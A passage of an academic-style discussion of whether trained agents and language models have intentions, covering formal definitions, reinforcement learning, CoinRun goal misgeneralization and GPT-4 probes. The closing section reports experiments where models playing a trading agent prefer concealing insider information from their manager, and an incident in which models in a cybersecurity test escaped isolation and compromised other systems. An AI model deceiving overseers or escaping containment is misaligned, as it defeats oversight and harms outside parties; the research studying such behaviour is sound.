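Neither reading helps if the agent's only alternative is equally good. Suppose the payment is worth 4 to Bob, so burning the garage is worth 4 − 3 − 1 = 0, the same as leaving, and his rule for ties makes him burn it. Leaving is already as good as burning without any outcome being guaranteed, so Bob intends no outcome under Definition 6 on either reading. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definitions give an odder result: Bob intends to burn the garage, since he had an alternative and didn't expect it to be better, but he intends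 to affect no outcome by burning it. If the payment were worth 4.01, he would intend to be paid.

Bob's utilities give him a reason to burn the garage, although the costs exactly balance it, and without the payment he would have left the garage alone. This counts against defending the claim above by saying that his utilities give him no reason to burn the garage rather than leave it.

One possible fix is to require that the guarantee make the alternative strictly better than what the agent does. Leaving does not qualify when it only ties, and guaranteeing the payment raises the value of leaving to 4, so Bob intends the payment. The fix fails when the agent gives up nothing by acting as it does. If people were certain to watch, the recommender would earn 1 whatever it showed, and no alternative could earn more. The table shows whether each version identifies the intention we would expect,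 assuming that the reference set contains every alternative.

| Case | Same alternative throughout | Necessary for every alternative | Strictly better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob uses the match, and the lighter is as good | Yes | No | Yes |
| The payment is worth 4, and leaving is as good | No | No | Yes |
| The recommender shows addictive videos | Yes | No | No |

The best of the three options is to keep to the same alternative and accept equality, provided that exact ties between acting and not acting are rare. They probably are rare when utilities can take any value. Actions that don't reduce utility are likely to be more common than such ties, at least in simple models of programs.

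Ties also matter for Ward and colleagues' other version of their definition, which depends on whether the agent changes its policy when an outcome is guaranteed. If people were certain to watch, the recommender would lose nothing by continuing to show addictive videos, so it might continue, and its behaviour would not reveal the intention it has under Definition 6. To prove that the two versions agree, Ward and colleagues assume that an agent keeps its original policy over the alternative only when it gains strictly more by doing so.

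## Whether an agent without a model of the world can intend

Most accounts of intention start from what an agent believes its actions will cause. A model-free agent seems to have no such beliefs, because it learned its policy by trial and error and selects an action in each state without predicting the result. If intending a result requires foreseeing it, such an agent intends nothing, even if its behaviour looks purposeful.

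### Learning by trial and error

Suppose a programmer trains Bob in a simulator that rebuilds the garage after every round. For each action in each state, Bob keeps an estimate of the total reward he will collect from then on. After acting, he compares this estimate with the reward he has just received plus his estimate for the state he has reached. As *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) explains, looking one step ahead like this gives a slightly better estimate than the old one, even while the later estimates are still rough. The update rule is

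*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α[*r* + γ*V*(*s′*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)]

Here *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the estimate for action *a* in state *s*, *r* is the reward just received, and *V*(*s′*) is the estimate for the next state. The discount factor γ reduces the weight of later rewards, and the learning rate α sets how much each experience changes the estimate. The term in square brackets is the temporal-difference error, which is positive when things go better than expected and negative when they go worse.

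Every estimate starts at 0, with α = 0.5 and γ = 1. In the first round, Bob burns the garage and gets a reward of −1 for the effort. The error is −1 + 0 − 0 = −1, so his estimate for burning falls to −0.5. He then collects 10 − 3 = 7 in the ashes, and his estimate for that state rises to 3.5. When he burns the garage in the second round, the error is −1 + 3.5 + 0.5 = 3, so his estimate for burning rises to 1.

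| Rounds of burning | Estimate for burning | Estimate for the ashes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 5.25 |
| 3 | 2.63 | 6.13 |
| 4 | 3.88 | 6.56 |
| Many | 6 | 7 |

After one round, burning looks worse than leaving, which still has an estimate of 0. If Bob always took the action with the highest estimate, he would never burn the garage again, so the programmer makes him try other actions now and then. When training ends, the programmer freezes the policy. Bob now burns the garage because the estimate for burning is 6 and the estimate for leaving is 0.

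### What the values hold and lack

The value of 6 combines the effort, the payment and the loss of the car into one number. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a maze with a reward at the goal, where a square *d* steps from the goal is worth γ to the power *d*. The values show whether a move brings the agent closer to the goal, but not which of several equally distant squares the move leads to. Different models of the world can therefore produce the same values.

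But someone who knows the rewards and the possible states can often work out from the values where each action leads. Burning costs 1 and is worth 6, so it must lead to a state worth 7, and only the ashes are worth 7. Letcher and colleagues prove that in a deterministic world with finitely many states, this works for almost every reward function. It fails if two states have the same value, for example if Bob could also reach a state where he has sold the garage for 7. Letcher and colleagues' general guarantee for actions with uncertain results requires at least as many goals as states.

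In experiments, much less was sometimes enough. A simulated arm was trained to reach four positions, and its values, though rough, were enough to recover an accurate model of its movement. Policies trained inside that model did almost as well as possible on new goals, including reaching a given speed.

Bob's values thus contain information about what burning leads to, but only an outsider can extract it. Even the outsider recovers only the state with the ashes, in which Bob has both the payment and the ruined car. The policy alone contains even less information. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) shows that an optimal policy contains *n* log *m* bits of information about a world with *n* states and *m* actions in each. A policy for one state with two actions therefore contains one bit, which is just enough to record that burning is better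 than leaving.

### The argument that model-free agents can intend

Hal Ashton and Matija Franklin argue in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* that a model-free agent can still have intent. They start from Duff's definition, which requires a desire, a belief and acting on that belief, but no planning. Reward supplies the desire, and the link that training creates between act and outcome serves as the belief. If burning the garage brings the payment more often than leaving does, training makes Bob more likely to burn it, so in a sense he burns it because doing so has got him paid. They admit that this may stretch the word "belief" too far.

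They support the argument by comparing such agents with people acting out of habit. A driver who brakes at a red light while talking to a passenger brakes intentionally without deliberating. The economist Herbert Simon described intuition as recognition, where a familiar situation triggers a stored response, and a policy works in much the same way.

However, the account of habit that Ashton and Franklin take from the philosopher Markus Schlosser requires the agent to have a conscious intention when she acts or to have consciously formed a relevant one in the past, so a stored response is not enough. The driver learned to brake to avoid hitting anyone, and she can say so if asked, but Bob never had such a thought. Habits show that people can intend a result without deliberating about it at the time, but not that anyone can intend a result they never foresaw.

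The law also treats some unreflective acts as unintended. Courts have acquitted people who committed what would otherwise be crimes in their sleep, because they were unaware of what they were doing. Ashton and Franklin acknowledge that if model-free agents are like sleepwalkers, perhaps they can't act intentionally. They think that fast, unreflective thinking is closer to provocation, a defence that reduces the blame for a killing without removing it. But someone who lashes out when provoked knows what he is doing, whereas Bob has no more awareness of the fire than a sleepwalker would. (If intent required conscious awareness, it might also exclude programs that do plan.)

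Ashton and Franklin also have a practical reason to look for intent in algorithms. Fraud and other offences involving deception depend on what the actor meant to do, so the law could not apply them to algorithms if algorithms never had intent. A test for intent would therefore be useful, but this isn't evidence that any program would pass it.

### The agent together with its training

They conclude less than their title suggests, conceding that a model-free agent may count as intentional only together with its training environment. They reason that intent is a state of the actor's mind, so we should judge it by whatever the actor used to form its strategy. For a model-free agent, that is the training data or the simulator that generated it.

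In Bob's case, the simulator contains the link between the ruined garage and the payment, and the programmer can change the simulator and retrain him. If the insurer pays in every round whatever Bob does, he learns to leave, but if a scrapyard crushes the car in every round, he still learns to burn the garage. Training therefore produced an agent that burns garages because of the payment, not because of the loss of the car. Ward and colleagues make the same comparisons, but with Bob's own reasoning instead of retraining.

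The trained Bob makes no such comparisons. If he moves to a town where the insurer pays everyone, he will keep burning garages unless the states in his policy record the difference. A critic can say that his training explains his behaviour only in the way that natural selection explains why a sunflower turns towards the sun. Turning helps the plant grow, but the plant doesn't intend to grow. A defender can reply that reward changed Bob through the results of his own acts, whereas selection works over generations. That makes him more like an animal with a learned habit than like a sunflower, but it doesn't give him foresight.

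### The test of failure and the test by disappointment

Under Duff's test of failure, an agent intends an effect if he would see the act as a failure without it. A model-free Bob has no view about separate effects, but he has an expected return, and what he receives can fall short of it. For agents with a value function, Ashton and Franklin suggest a test of aims based on disappointment. They don't develop the test, but the temporal-difference error is a natural measure of disappointment.

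After the fire, Bob expects 7. If one thing then turns out differently, he gets one of these surprises:

| What happens after the fire | What Bob receives | Surprise |
|---|---|---|
| The insurer pays and the car is ruined | 7 | 0 |
| The insurer refuses the claim | −3 | −10 |
| The car survives | 10 | +3 |

Only the refused claim disappoints him, so on this test he intends the payment and not the loss of the car. He also intends the fire, as a means to the payment, because if the match goes out and the round ends, he has lost 1 when he expected to gain 6, a surprise of −7. On this test he can intend even an unlikely outcome. If the payment were worth 1,000 with a 1 per cent chance of arriving, he would still expect 7 after the fire, and a refusal would still be a surprise of −10.

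The test gives the wrong answer if Bob mildly welcomes the loss of the car. If the loss adds 0.5 to his utility, he expects 10.5 after the fire. If the car survives, he gets 10, a surprise of −0.5, so the test implies that he intended to destroy the car. Yet he would have burned the garage for the money alone, and the loss becomes one of his reasons only if he values it at more than 1.

Outcomes Bob can't influence cause the same trouble. Suppose he values sunshine at 2, and every day of his training was sunny. Rain after the fire would disappoint him, but he didn't burn the garage to make the sun shine.

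Duff's word "failure" is stricter than "disappointment". One test for it is whether the act would have been worse than the alternative without the effect. If the car's loss is worth 0.5, burning without that loss is still worth 9, compared with 0 for leaving, so the act succeeds. Burning without the payment is worth −0.5, so the act fails. Rain no longer matters, because it lowers the value of burning and leaving equally.

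This stricter test has its own fault when Bob has two sufficient reasons. If he values the loss of the car at 2, burning is worth 1 without the payment and 9 without the loss. Both are better than leaving, so the act still succeeds when either outcome is missing, and the test implies that Bob intends neither. Ward and colleagues' definition gives the better answer that he intends both.

Whichever version we use, someone else has to identify what Bob missed, because he registers only a shortfall of 10 and would register the same shortfall if the payment arrived with a fine of 10. An observer needs a model of the world to remove one effect and keep the others. Ashton and Franklin accept that explaining a model-free agent's behaviour requires a model.

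The test also depends on a part of the agent that may not affect its actions. Some training methods use a value function only to improve a separate policy. The programmer can delete the value function after training, and the agent will behave exactly as before, but it will no longer have a value estimate that an outcome could fall short of.

### No intention without foresight

On the opposing view, an agent can't intend an outcome that it doesn't represent. Ashton's own requirement of foresight and Ward and colleagues' reliance on the agent's model of the world both support this view. Bob's value of 6 represents an amount of reward, and many outcomes could produce that amount. He resembles Louis, who killed his uncle without knowing that the man was his uncle.

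A defender can point out that Louis hit the pedestrian by accident, whereas training made Bob burn garages because burning them led to payment, so the link between Bob's act and the payment is no accident. But Duff's definition requires Bob to act because of a belief, and a reliable link isn't a belief. If Bob is only a table of numbers, then, as the opposing view holds, he doesn't seem to intend the payment, even though it explains why he acts as he does.

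A model-free agent could still have intentions. "Model-free" describes how an agent learned, and a large neural network may learn to represent parts of its environment even if nobody gave it a model or trained it to build one.

### What adaptable agents must have learned

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment if it performs close to the best possible under a large enough set of known changes to that environment.

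The proof uses the points where the agent changes its decision. Suppose a woman assigns a utility of −2 to carrying an umbrella and −5 to getting wet, so she should carry one if the chance of rain is above 0.4. We tell her that a machine will force rain with probability *q* and otherwise leave the weather alone. If she starts carrying the umbrella when *q* passes 0.25, we can solve 0.25 + 0.75*p* = 0.4 to find that the natural chance of rain, *p*, is 0.2. Her decisions encode this probability, whether or not she could state it. We could learn how clouds affect rain by making similar changes to the clouds.

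This theorem doesn't cover Bob, because it applies only to decisions that don't affect the environment, and Bob's decision starts a fire. Richens and Everitt expect that the result can be extended. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, do cover agents that change their environment, provided that they can pursue many different goals with several steps. They ask the agent to bet on whether an action will lead to a certain state more than *k* times in a series of tries. The value of *k* at which it changes its bet reveals the probability *P* of reaching that state. For goals of up to *n* steps and a failure rate δ relative to the best possible agent, the error in the estimate of *P* is at most

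√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

If *P* is 0.5 and the agent performs as well as possible on goals of up to 51 steps, the error is at most 0.1.

Bob pursues only one goal, so this theorem doesn't show that he has a model either. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate results of its actions need not learn one. They don't count a deterministic policy as meaningful evidence of a model, since a policy that always takes the same action is also deterministic. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random, but the estimates obtained from them are less accurate. A deterministic policy therefore doesn't show that an agent has foresight, but it makes a sufficiently capable agent's model easier to recover.

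### Whether the model is enough for intention

The model an agent must learn may still be too coarse to separate a means from a side effect. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves similar results for agents that do well on average, and notes that no such theorem can guarantee that an agent will make distinctions its goals never test. In the garage model, the payment and the loss of the car always occur together, so Bob need not represent them separately. He would have more reason to distinguish them if his training also included garages with no car nearby and uninsured sheds.

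Knowing which state follows each action may not be enough even then. Richens and colleagues point out that these transitions don't generally reveal causal relations between variables in the same state. Bob could predict that burning the garage leads to a payment and a ruined car without knowing whether he was paid for the garage or for the car. Nayebi adds that if results are uncertain, the transitions don't determine what would have happened on the same occasion under a different action, and Ward and colleagues' definition requires that comparison. In a deterministic world like the garage model, the transitions do determine this, but Bob would still have to know what the insurer pays for.

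Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, looked for such knowledge in a model-free agent that plays Crafter, a simplified version of Minecraft. The agent can collect a diamond only if it has an iron pickaxe. They edited game states to add or remove each item, and in 95.6 per cent of cases the value function gave its highest value to the state with both. So the values depended on whether the agent could collect the diamond, not just on whether there was one. Naderi and colleagues call this a world model, but a value can respond to the right combination of items without predicting that the agent will end up with a diamond. They also tested the value function rather than the policy, which chooses the agent's actions.

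The same agent ended 69 per cent of its games by walking into lava. In this game, the agent loses reward when it loses health but not when it dies in lava, and Naderi and colleagues suggest that it chose to die to escape further losses. When they retrained it with a penalty for death, it stopped. This result is weak evidence about the agent's purpose, since a large enough penalty would discourage walking into lava whatever the reason for it. Retraining the agent with no penalty for losing health would be a better test.

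Even an accurate model gives an agent intentions only if the model affects what the agent does. Richens and colleagues caution that their theorem shows only that a policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. Richens and Everitt discuss some evidence of such use in a language model trained on the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board inside the network, and when they altered it, the network's predictions of legal moves changed to match. If altering Bob's internal representation of the payment stopped him from burning the garage, that would be good evidence that he burns it to get paid.

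## Tests of intention on trained agents and language models

An observer who can't inspect Bob's reasoning and doesn't know his utilities can still test his intention by changing his circumstances and watching what he does. If she arranges for the insurer to pay him whether or not his garage burns, and he no longer burns it, she has evidence that he burned it for the payment.

Ward and colleagues base a behavioural definition of intention on this idea. They represent an agent as a map from interventions to policies, which they call a policy oracle. For every change someone could make to the causal model, the map gives the policy the agent would then follow. Let Γ be the map and *M* the original model, so that Γ(*M*) is the agent's actual policy. The agent intends an outcome if the outcome belongs to some set *Y* for which

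Γ(*M*) ≠ Γ(*M* with *Y* fixed)

As in Definition 6, each variable in *Y* keeps the value it has under the actual policy, in the settings chosen for it, and the choice must contain nothing unnecessary. The formula doesn't include the agent's utility.

In the garage model, Bob's map gives "burn". It changes to "leave" if any of the three outcomes he intends under Definition 6 is guaranteed, but still gives "burn" if only the loss of the car is guaranteed. So the observer reaches the same verdicts about Bob's intentions by watching him as by applying Definition 6.

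### When the two definitions agree

Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural definition agrees with Definition 6 if the agent maximises its expected utility under every intervention and prefers its actual policy to an alternative only when the actual policy is strictly better.

The proof uses the fact that guaranteeing the outcomes a policy already brings about doesn't change what the policy is worth. For example, burning is worth 6 to Bob with or without the guarantee. So if an optimal agent switches to an alternative once some outcomes are guaranteed, the alternative must then be worth at least as much as the original policy, which is the inequality in Definition 6. Conversely, if the inequality holds, the agent switches, either because the alternative is strictly better or, if the two are equally good, because the second condition requires it.

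The first condition is very strong, since an agent can't respond well to a change it doesn't know about. If the insurer decides to pay Bob regardless but doesn't tell him, he still burns the garage, and the observer wrongly concludes that the payment was not his reason. Ward and colleagues also warn that any system that adapts may count as having intentions under the behavioural definition. They consider the definition more appropriate for systems that are better modelled as rational agents.

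### Systems that would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (2023), by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, also relies on adaptation. It defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A guarantee is one such change, because it cuts the link between an action and an outcome. Kenton and colleagues want to know whether a system adapts to such changes at all, while Ward and colleagues use particular changes to find out what it intends.

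An ordinary thermostat is not an agent under Kenton and colleagues' definition, because if someone altered the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still turn the heater on when the room was cold. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the heater, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent. Kenton and colleagues take the same view of most programs that learn from rewards. Training in a different environment would have produced a different policy, but the finished policy is frozen and generally isn't an agent by itself. The model-free Bob, who keeps burning garages in a town where the insurer pays everyone, is an example.

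Ward and colleagues' test requires an agent's policy to change, but an agent with a fixed policy can in effect meet this requirement if it observes the intervention. A policy gives an action for each observation, and an observation can include news of the intervention. Bob's rule might be "burn the garage if the insurer pays only after a fire, and leave it alone if the insurer pays in any case". This fixed rule works like a map from interventions to policies, because the news about the insurer determines how he treats the garage. Tests on frozen programs treat a change in behaviour as a change of policy, and they work only if the program can observe what the tester has changed.

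### The coin at the end of the level

Ward and colleagues first apply their definition to agents that play CoinRun, a two-dimensional video game. The player starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to collect a coin, which is the only source of reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the coin was always at the right end of the level during training. When the researchers then put it in random places, the agent still played competently, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end.

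*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that more varied training changed the result in a replication. An agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20 per cent of the level went on to collect coins anywhere.

Ward and colleagues conclude that the first agent did not intend to get the coin, because it carried on to the end of the level even with a coin directly in front of it. The second agent took the coin and stopped heading for the end, so they conclude that it did. They acknowledge that a full test would have to cover every minimal set of outcomes that includes the coin, which is infeasible. Strictly, the experiment shows only that getting the coin was not on its own a sufficient reason for the first agent's policy.

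The experiment also differs from the one in the definition, which guarantees the outcome. Putting a coin in front of an agent only makes the coin easy to get. An agent that wanted the coin would stop trying to get it if it were sure to have it, but would still take a coin within reach. A true guarantee would be hard to arrange, since reaching the coin ends the round and leaves no behaviour to observe. The experiment is closer to showing Bob the uninsured shed, because it separated two outcomes that had always occurred together, the coin and the end of the level, to see which one the agent pursued. The result is good evidence about whether the agent intends to get the coin. It doesn't establish that the first agent intends to reach the end, because an agent that just keeps moving right would do the same.

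How often an agent gets the coin is much weaker evidence of what it intends. In a follow-up study, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained with the coin at the end got a randomly placed coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The study suggests that the first agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava. It collected coins that lay in its way and moved past the others.

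### Conversations with GPT-4

Ward and colleagues also tested their definition on GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. They gave it a prompt, added a sentence that guaranteed some outcome, and checked whether the meaning of its reply changed.

In the first conversation, a user thinks he is having a heart attack and asks whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 tells him to call the emergency number and not to treat himself. If he adds that an ambulance is already on the way, GPT-4 tells him to chew an aspirin unless he is allergic. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended its first reply to make him seek medical help.

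In the second, they instruct GPT-4 to make the user say "banana" once. When the user asks what to have for breakfast, GPT-4 suggests a long yellow fruit and invites him to guess. If he has already proposed a banana, it agrees and stops hinting, but if he has proposed an apple, it keeps steering him towards a banana. In another version, the user will say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 first hints at "monkey" and, once the user has said it, turns to "banana", as one would expect if the first word were a means to the second.

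These conversations, from 2024 and with an older model, are only illustrations, because Ward and colleagues show single exchanges and don't report how often each result occurred. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two replies can differ even if nothing relevant has changed.

The banana test is more convincing than the heart attack test because the apple serves as a control. Both versions add a fruit to the user's question, but only the banana stops the hints. The heart attack test has no control, so the ambulance might have changed the advice either because help was assured or because it made a real heart attack seem more likely and aspirin therefore more appropriate. A better test would add a sentence that makes the emergency equally credible without sending help, for example that a doctor has looked at the symptoms and agrees that it is a heart attack.

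### When a new sentence changes more than the outcome

In one of Ward and colleagues' examples, the definition leads to a doubtful conclusion. A user asks GPT-4 to translate a French text that turns out to be instructions for making an explosive, and it does. If he adds that he already knows how to make the explosive, and names it, GPT-4 refuses. Because GPT-4's behaviour changes when the user is guaranteed to have the knowledge already, the definition implies that it intended to give him that knowledge.

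Ward and colleagues offer two interpretations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive. It would then resemble Louis, who didn't know that the pedestrian was his uncle, and the definition would wrongly ascribe the intention. Alternatively, GPT-4 may have known all along, and the explicit mention led it to put avoiding harm ahead of being helpful. In that case, they say, giving the user the instructions may have been intentional.

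The same problem can arise with any prompt. An intervention in a causal model fixes one variable and leaves the agent's utility and other beliefs unchanged, but a sentence in a prompt also gives the model information and can affect what it tries to do. Suppose a letter tells Bob that the insurer will pay him in any case and that its inspectors are now watching his garage. If he doesn't burn the garage, we can't tell whether he has lost his reason to burn it or is afraid of being caught.

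The opposite error can occur when a model doesn't believe the added sentence and carries on as before, even though it was acting to bring about the outcome that the sentence describes. A tester can reduce both errors by comparing the model's responses to several sentences that share everything except the guarantee. For the translation, one of them should name the explosive without saying that the user knows how to make it. If GPT-4 refused that request too, the guarantee would probably not explain the original refusal.

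Even then, the tester would have to establish what the model had recognised at the start. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) makes a similar point about deception, which requires an agent to mislead another while privately representing the facts accurately. If an experiment can't show both, the paper recommends caution with words that imply a mental state.

### Intentions read from graphs of behaviour

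Another line of work infers intentions without intervening. In *Policy Graphs and Intention*, Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2025) watch an agent and describe each state by a few plain facts, such as what the agent is holding. They record how often it takes each action in each state and where the action leads, and draw the result as a graph. The investigator proposes a "desire", a set of states and an action to perform in them. As in their 2024 paper, the value of an intention is the probability that the agent will fulfil the desire, here summed over all paths through the graph that lead to it. The investigator attributes the intention to the agent only where this probability reaches a chosen threshold, here 0.5.

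They tested this on Overcooked-AI, a cooperative game in which two players put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, collect it in a dish and deliver it. Only delivery scores points. The graphs came from 1,500 rounds of up to 400 steps, in two kitchen layouts. The proposed desires were to put an onion in an empty pot, to add one to a pot already in use, and to deliver soup. In the cramped layout, the graphs showed that one agent mostly cooked and the other mostly served.

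In one state in that layout, an agent is standing with a dish in front of finished soup, and its intention to serve is 0.505, just enough to count. With a threshold of 0.51, it would have no intention to serve in this state. Judging from the graph, the value is so low because the other agent may be about to fetch a dish as well and would then be stuck with it, so the first agent often gives up serving and leaves the soup to its partner.

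In the other layout, a counter separates the players, and one of them can only pass things across. The method attributed no intentions to this player, because the player could not fulfil any of the proposed desires itself. Yet one trained pair averaged a score of 395 in this layout, which is impossible without passing. An investigator might have found an intention by proposing a desire to pass onions, but the graph showed no sign of such a desire.

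In *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs*, Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues (2025) apply the method to 830 recordings of a vehicle in city traffic, each about twenty seconds long. They propose safe desires, such as keeping in lane, and unsafe ones, such as ignoring a stop sign. The table shows how often they could attribute an intention and the probability that the vehicle then fulfilled it.

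| Proposed desire | Intention attributed | Probability of fulfilment |
|---|---|---|
| Any desire | 75.7% | 92.0% |
| Any safe desire | 75.4% | 91.6% |
| Any unsafe desire | 6.2% | 85.9% |
| Slowing or stopping for pedestrians at a crosswalk | 1.0% | 83.6% |
| Ignoring a stop sign | 3.2% | 90.2% |

The last column is weaker evidence than it looks because it averages only the intention values that passed the threshold, so it could not have been below 50 per cent, and it comes from the same graph as the attributions. It measures how predictable the vehicle was, but the vehicle may not have been aiming at a predictable result. For example, the coin-ignoring agent in CoinRun would pass the threshold for intending to get the coin if it got the coin from a typical starting state as often as it did overall.

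The method also doesn't separate aims from side effects or oversights. An investigator could propose that Bob wants to burn garages with cars beside them, and his behaviour at the garage would fit that hypothesis perfectly. The vehicle counts as intending to ignore pedestrians if it doesn't brake for them at medium or high speed, even if it hasn't noticed them.

The method can also miss the real reason for an action. In one recording, the vehicle brakes after another car cuts in. The best explanation from the graph is that braking had a one in five chance of slightly helping the vehicle change to the left lane. Montese and colleagues think the vehicle was probably avoiding a collision, which was not among the desires they had proposed.

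### Experiments on newer models

Few researchers have applied a formal definition of intention to current language models, and nobody seems to have published a systematic repeat of the GPT-4 tests on a newer one. Researchers have done more work on goal-directedness, which *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) defines as how far a model uses its capabilities towards a given goal. Most of the models it tested, from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, were not fully goal-directed. But the tester supplies the goal, so the measure doesn't show which effects of its actions the model intends.

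*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) identifies two problems that also affect tests of intention. An agent may fail to pursue a goal because it lacks the ability, so its failure to adapt doesn't show that it lacks the intention. The agent in the study also responded to cues that looked like goals but had nothing to do with its task, so a change in behaviour isn't proof of intention either. The study therefore also examines the agent's internal activations for information about the goal.

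The experiments closest to a test of intention on current models come from a single-author preprint, *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026). It studies deception in Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, two models whose internal workings anyone can inspect. It measures the probabilities that a model gives to possible answers before the program picks one, which avoids a weakness of the GPT-4 conversations. In one experiment, when the program could pick a false answer, it did so about one time in five, even though the model usually gave the true one a higher probability.

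Asking a model afterwards what it intended cannot replace such measurements. Shkolnikov told the models to choose secretly among ten options and reply only "DONE". Every run had the same text up to that point, so each model was in the same state each time and could not have chosen differently between runs. Yet when asked later what they had chosen, the models gave answers spread over all ten options. When a secret choice was written in the text, they assigned it a probability of about 99.9 per cent.

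In the main experiment, the model plays Alpha, a trading program that has traded on a secret tip about a merger. It must report to its manager, Amy, who asks whether it had nonpublic information. In some versions Amy already knows about the tip, so a denial can't mislead her. This resembles Ashton's counterfactual test of whether an agent would act differently if its action could not produce the result. The table shows, in percentage points, how much each change raised the models' preference for concealing the tip.

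| Change to the prompt | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Amy does not already know, average | 33 | 13 |
| The same, with a positively framed question | 59 | 25 |
| The same, with a negatively framed question | 8 | 1 |
| Alpha is told to maximise returns, and concealment keeps the gains | 12 | 9 |
| The same, but concealment loses the gains (positive framing in both) | 3 | 4 |
| The prompt supplies the tactic of concealment as well as a motive | 48 | 24 |

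The first row is some evidence that the models conceal the tip partly because doing so can mislead Amy. But the effect almost disappears in Qwen when the question is framed negatively, and a follow-up on the exact wording of what Amy believes was inconclusive. Telling the models to maximise returns should make concealment less attractive when it loses money, but instead makes it slightly more attractive. Shkolnikov treats this comparison as exploratory because checks on whether the models had correctly represented the payoffs fell below standard.

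In a preprint, Shkolnikov concludes that no known experiment establishes that a deceptive objective belongs to the model itself, since the prompt or the training data could have supplied it. Shkolnikov applies the same reasoning to the Hugging Face incident, in which models taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolation and compromised other organisations' systems. In Shkolnikov's view, the incident is strong evidence of what the models can do, but not of malicious or deceptive agency, because the task prompt supplied the objective.

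An agent can intend an outcome even when its goal came from someone else. If a client pays Bob to burn down a warehouse, Bob still intends the fire. Shkolnikov's own definition of deceit allows for this, because it requires an intent to mislead but lets the objective come from outside. A model could therefore intend to mislead Amy while pursuing a goal someone else gave it. To show that the model has this intention, an experiment would have to find that its preference for concealment depends reliably on whether Amy can be misled, however the question is phrased.
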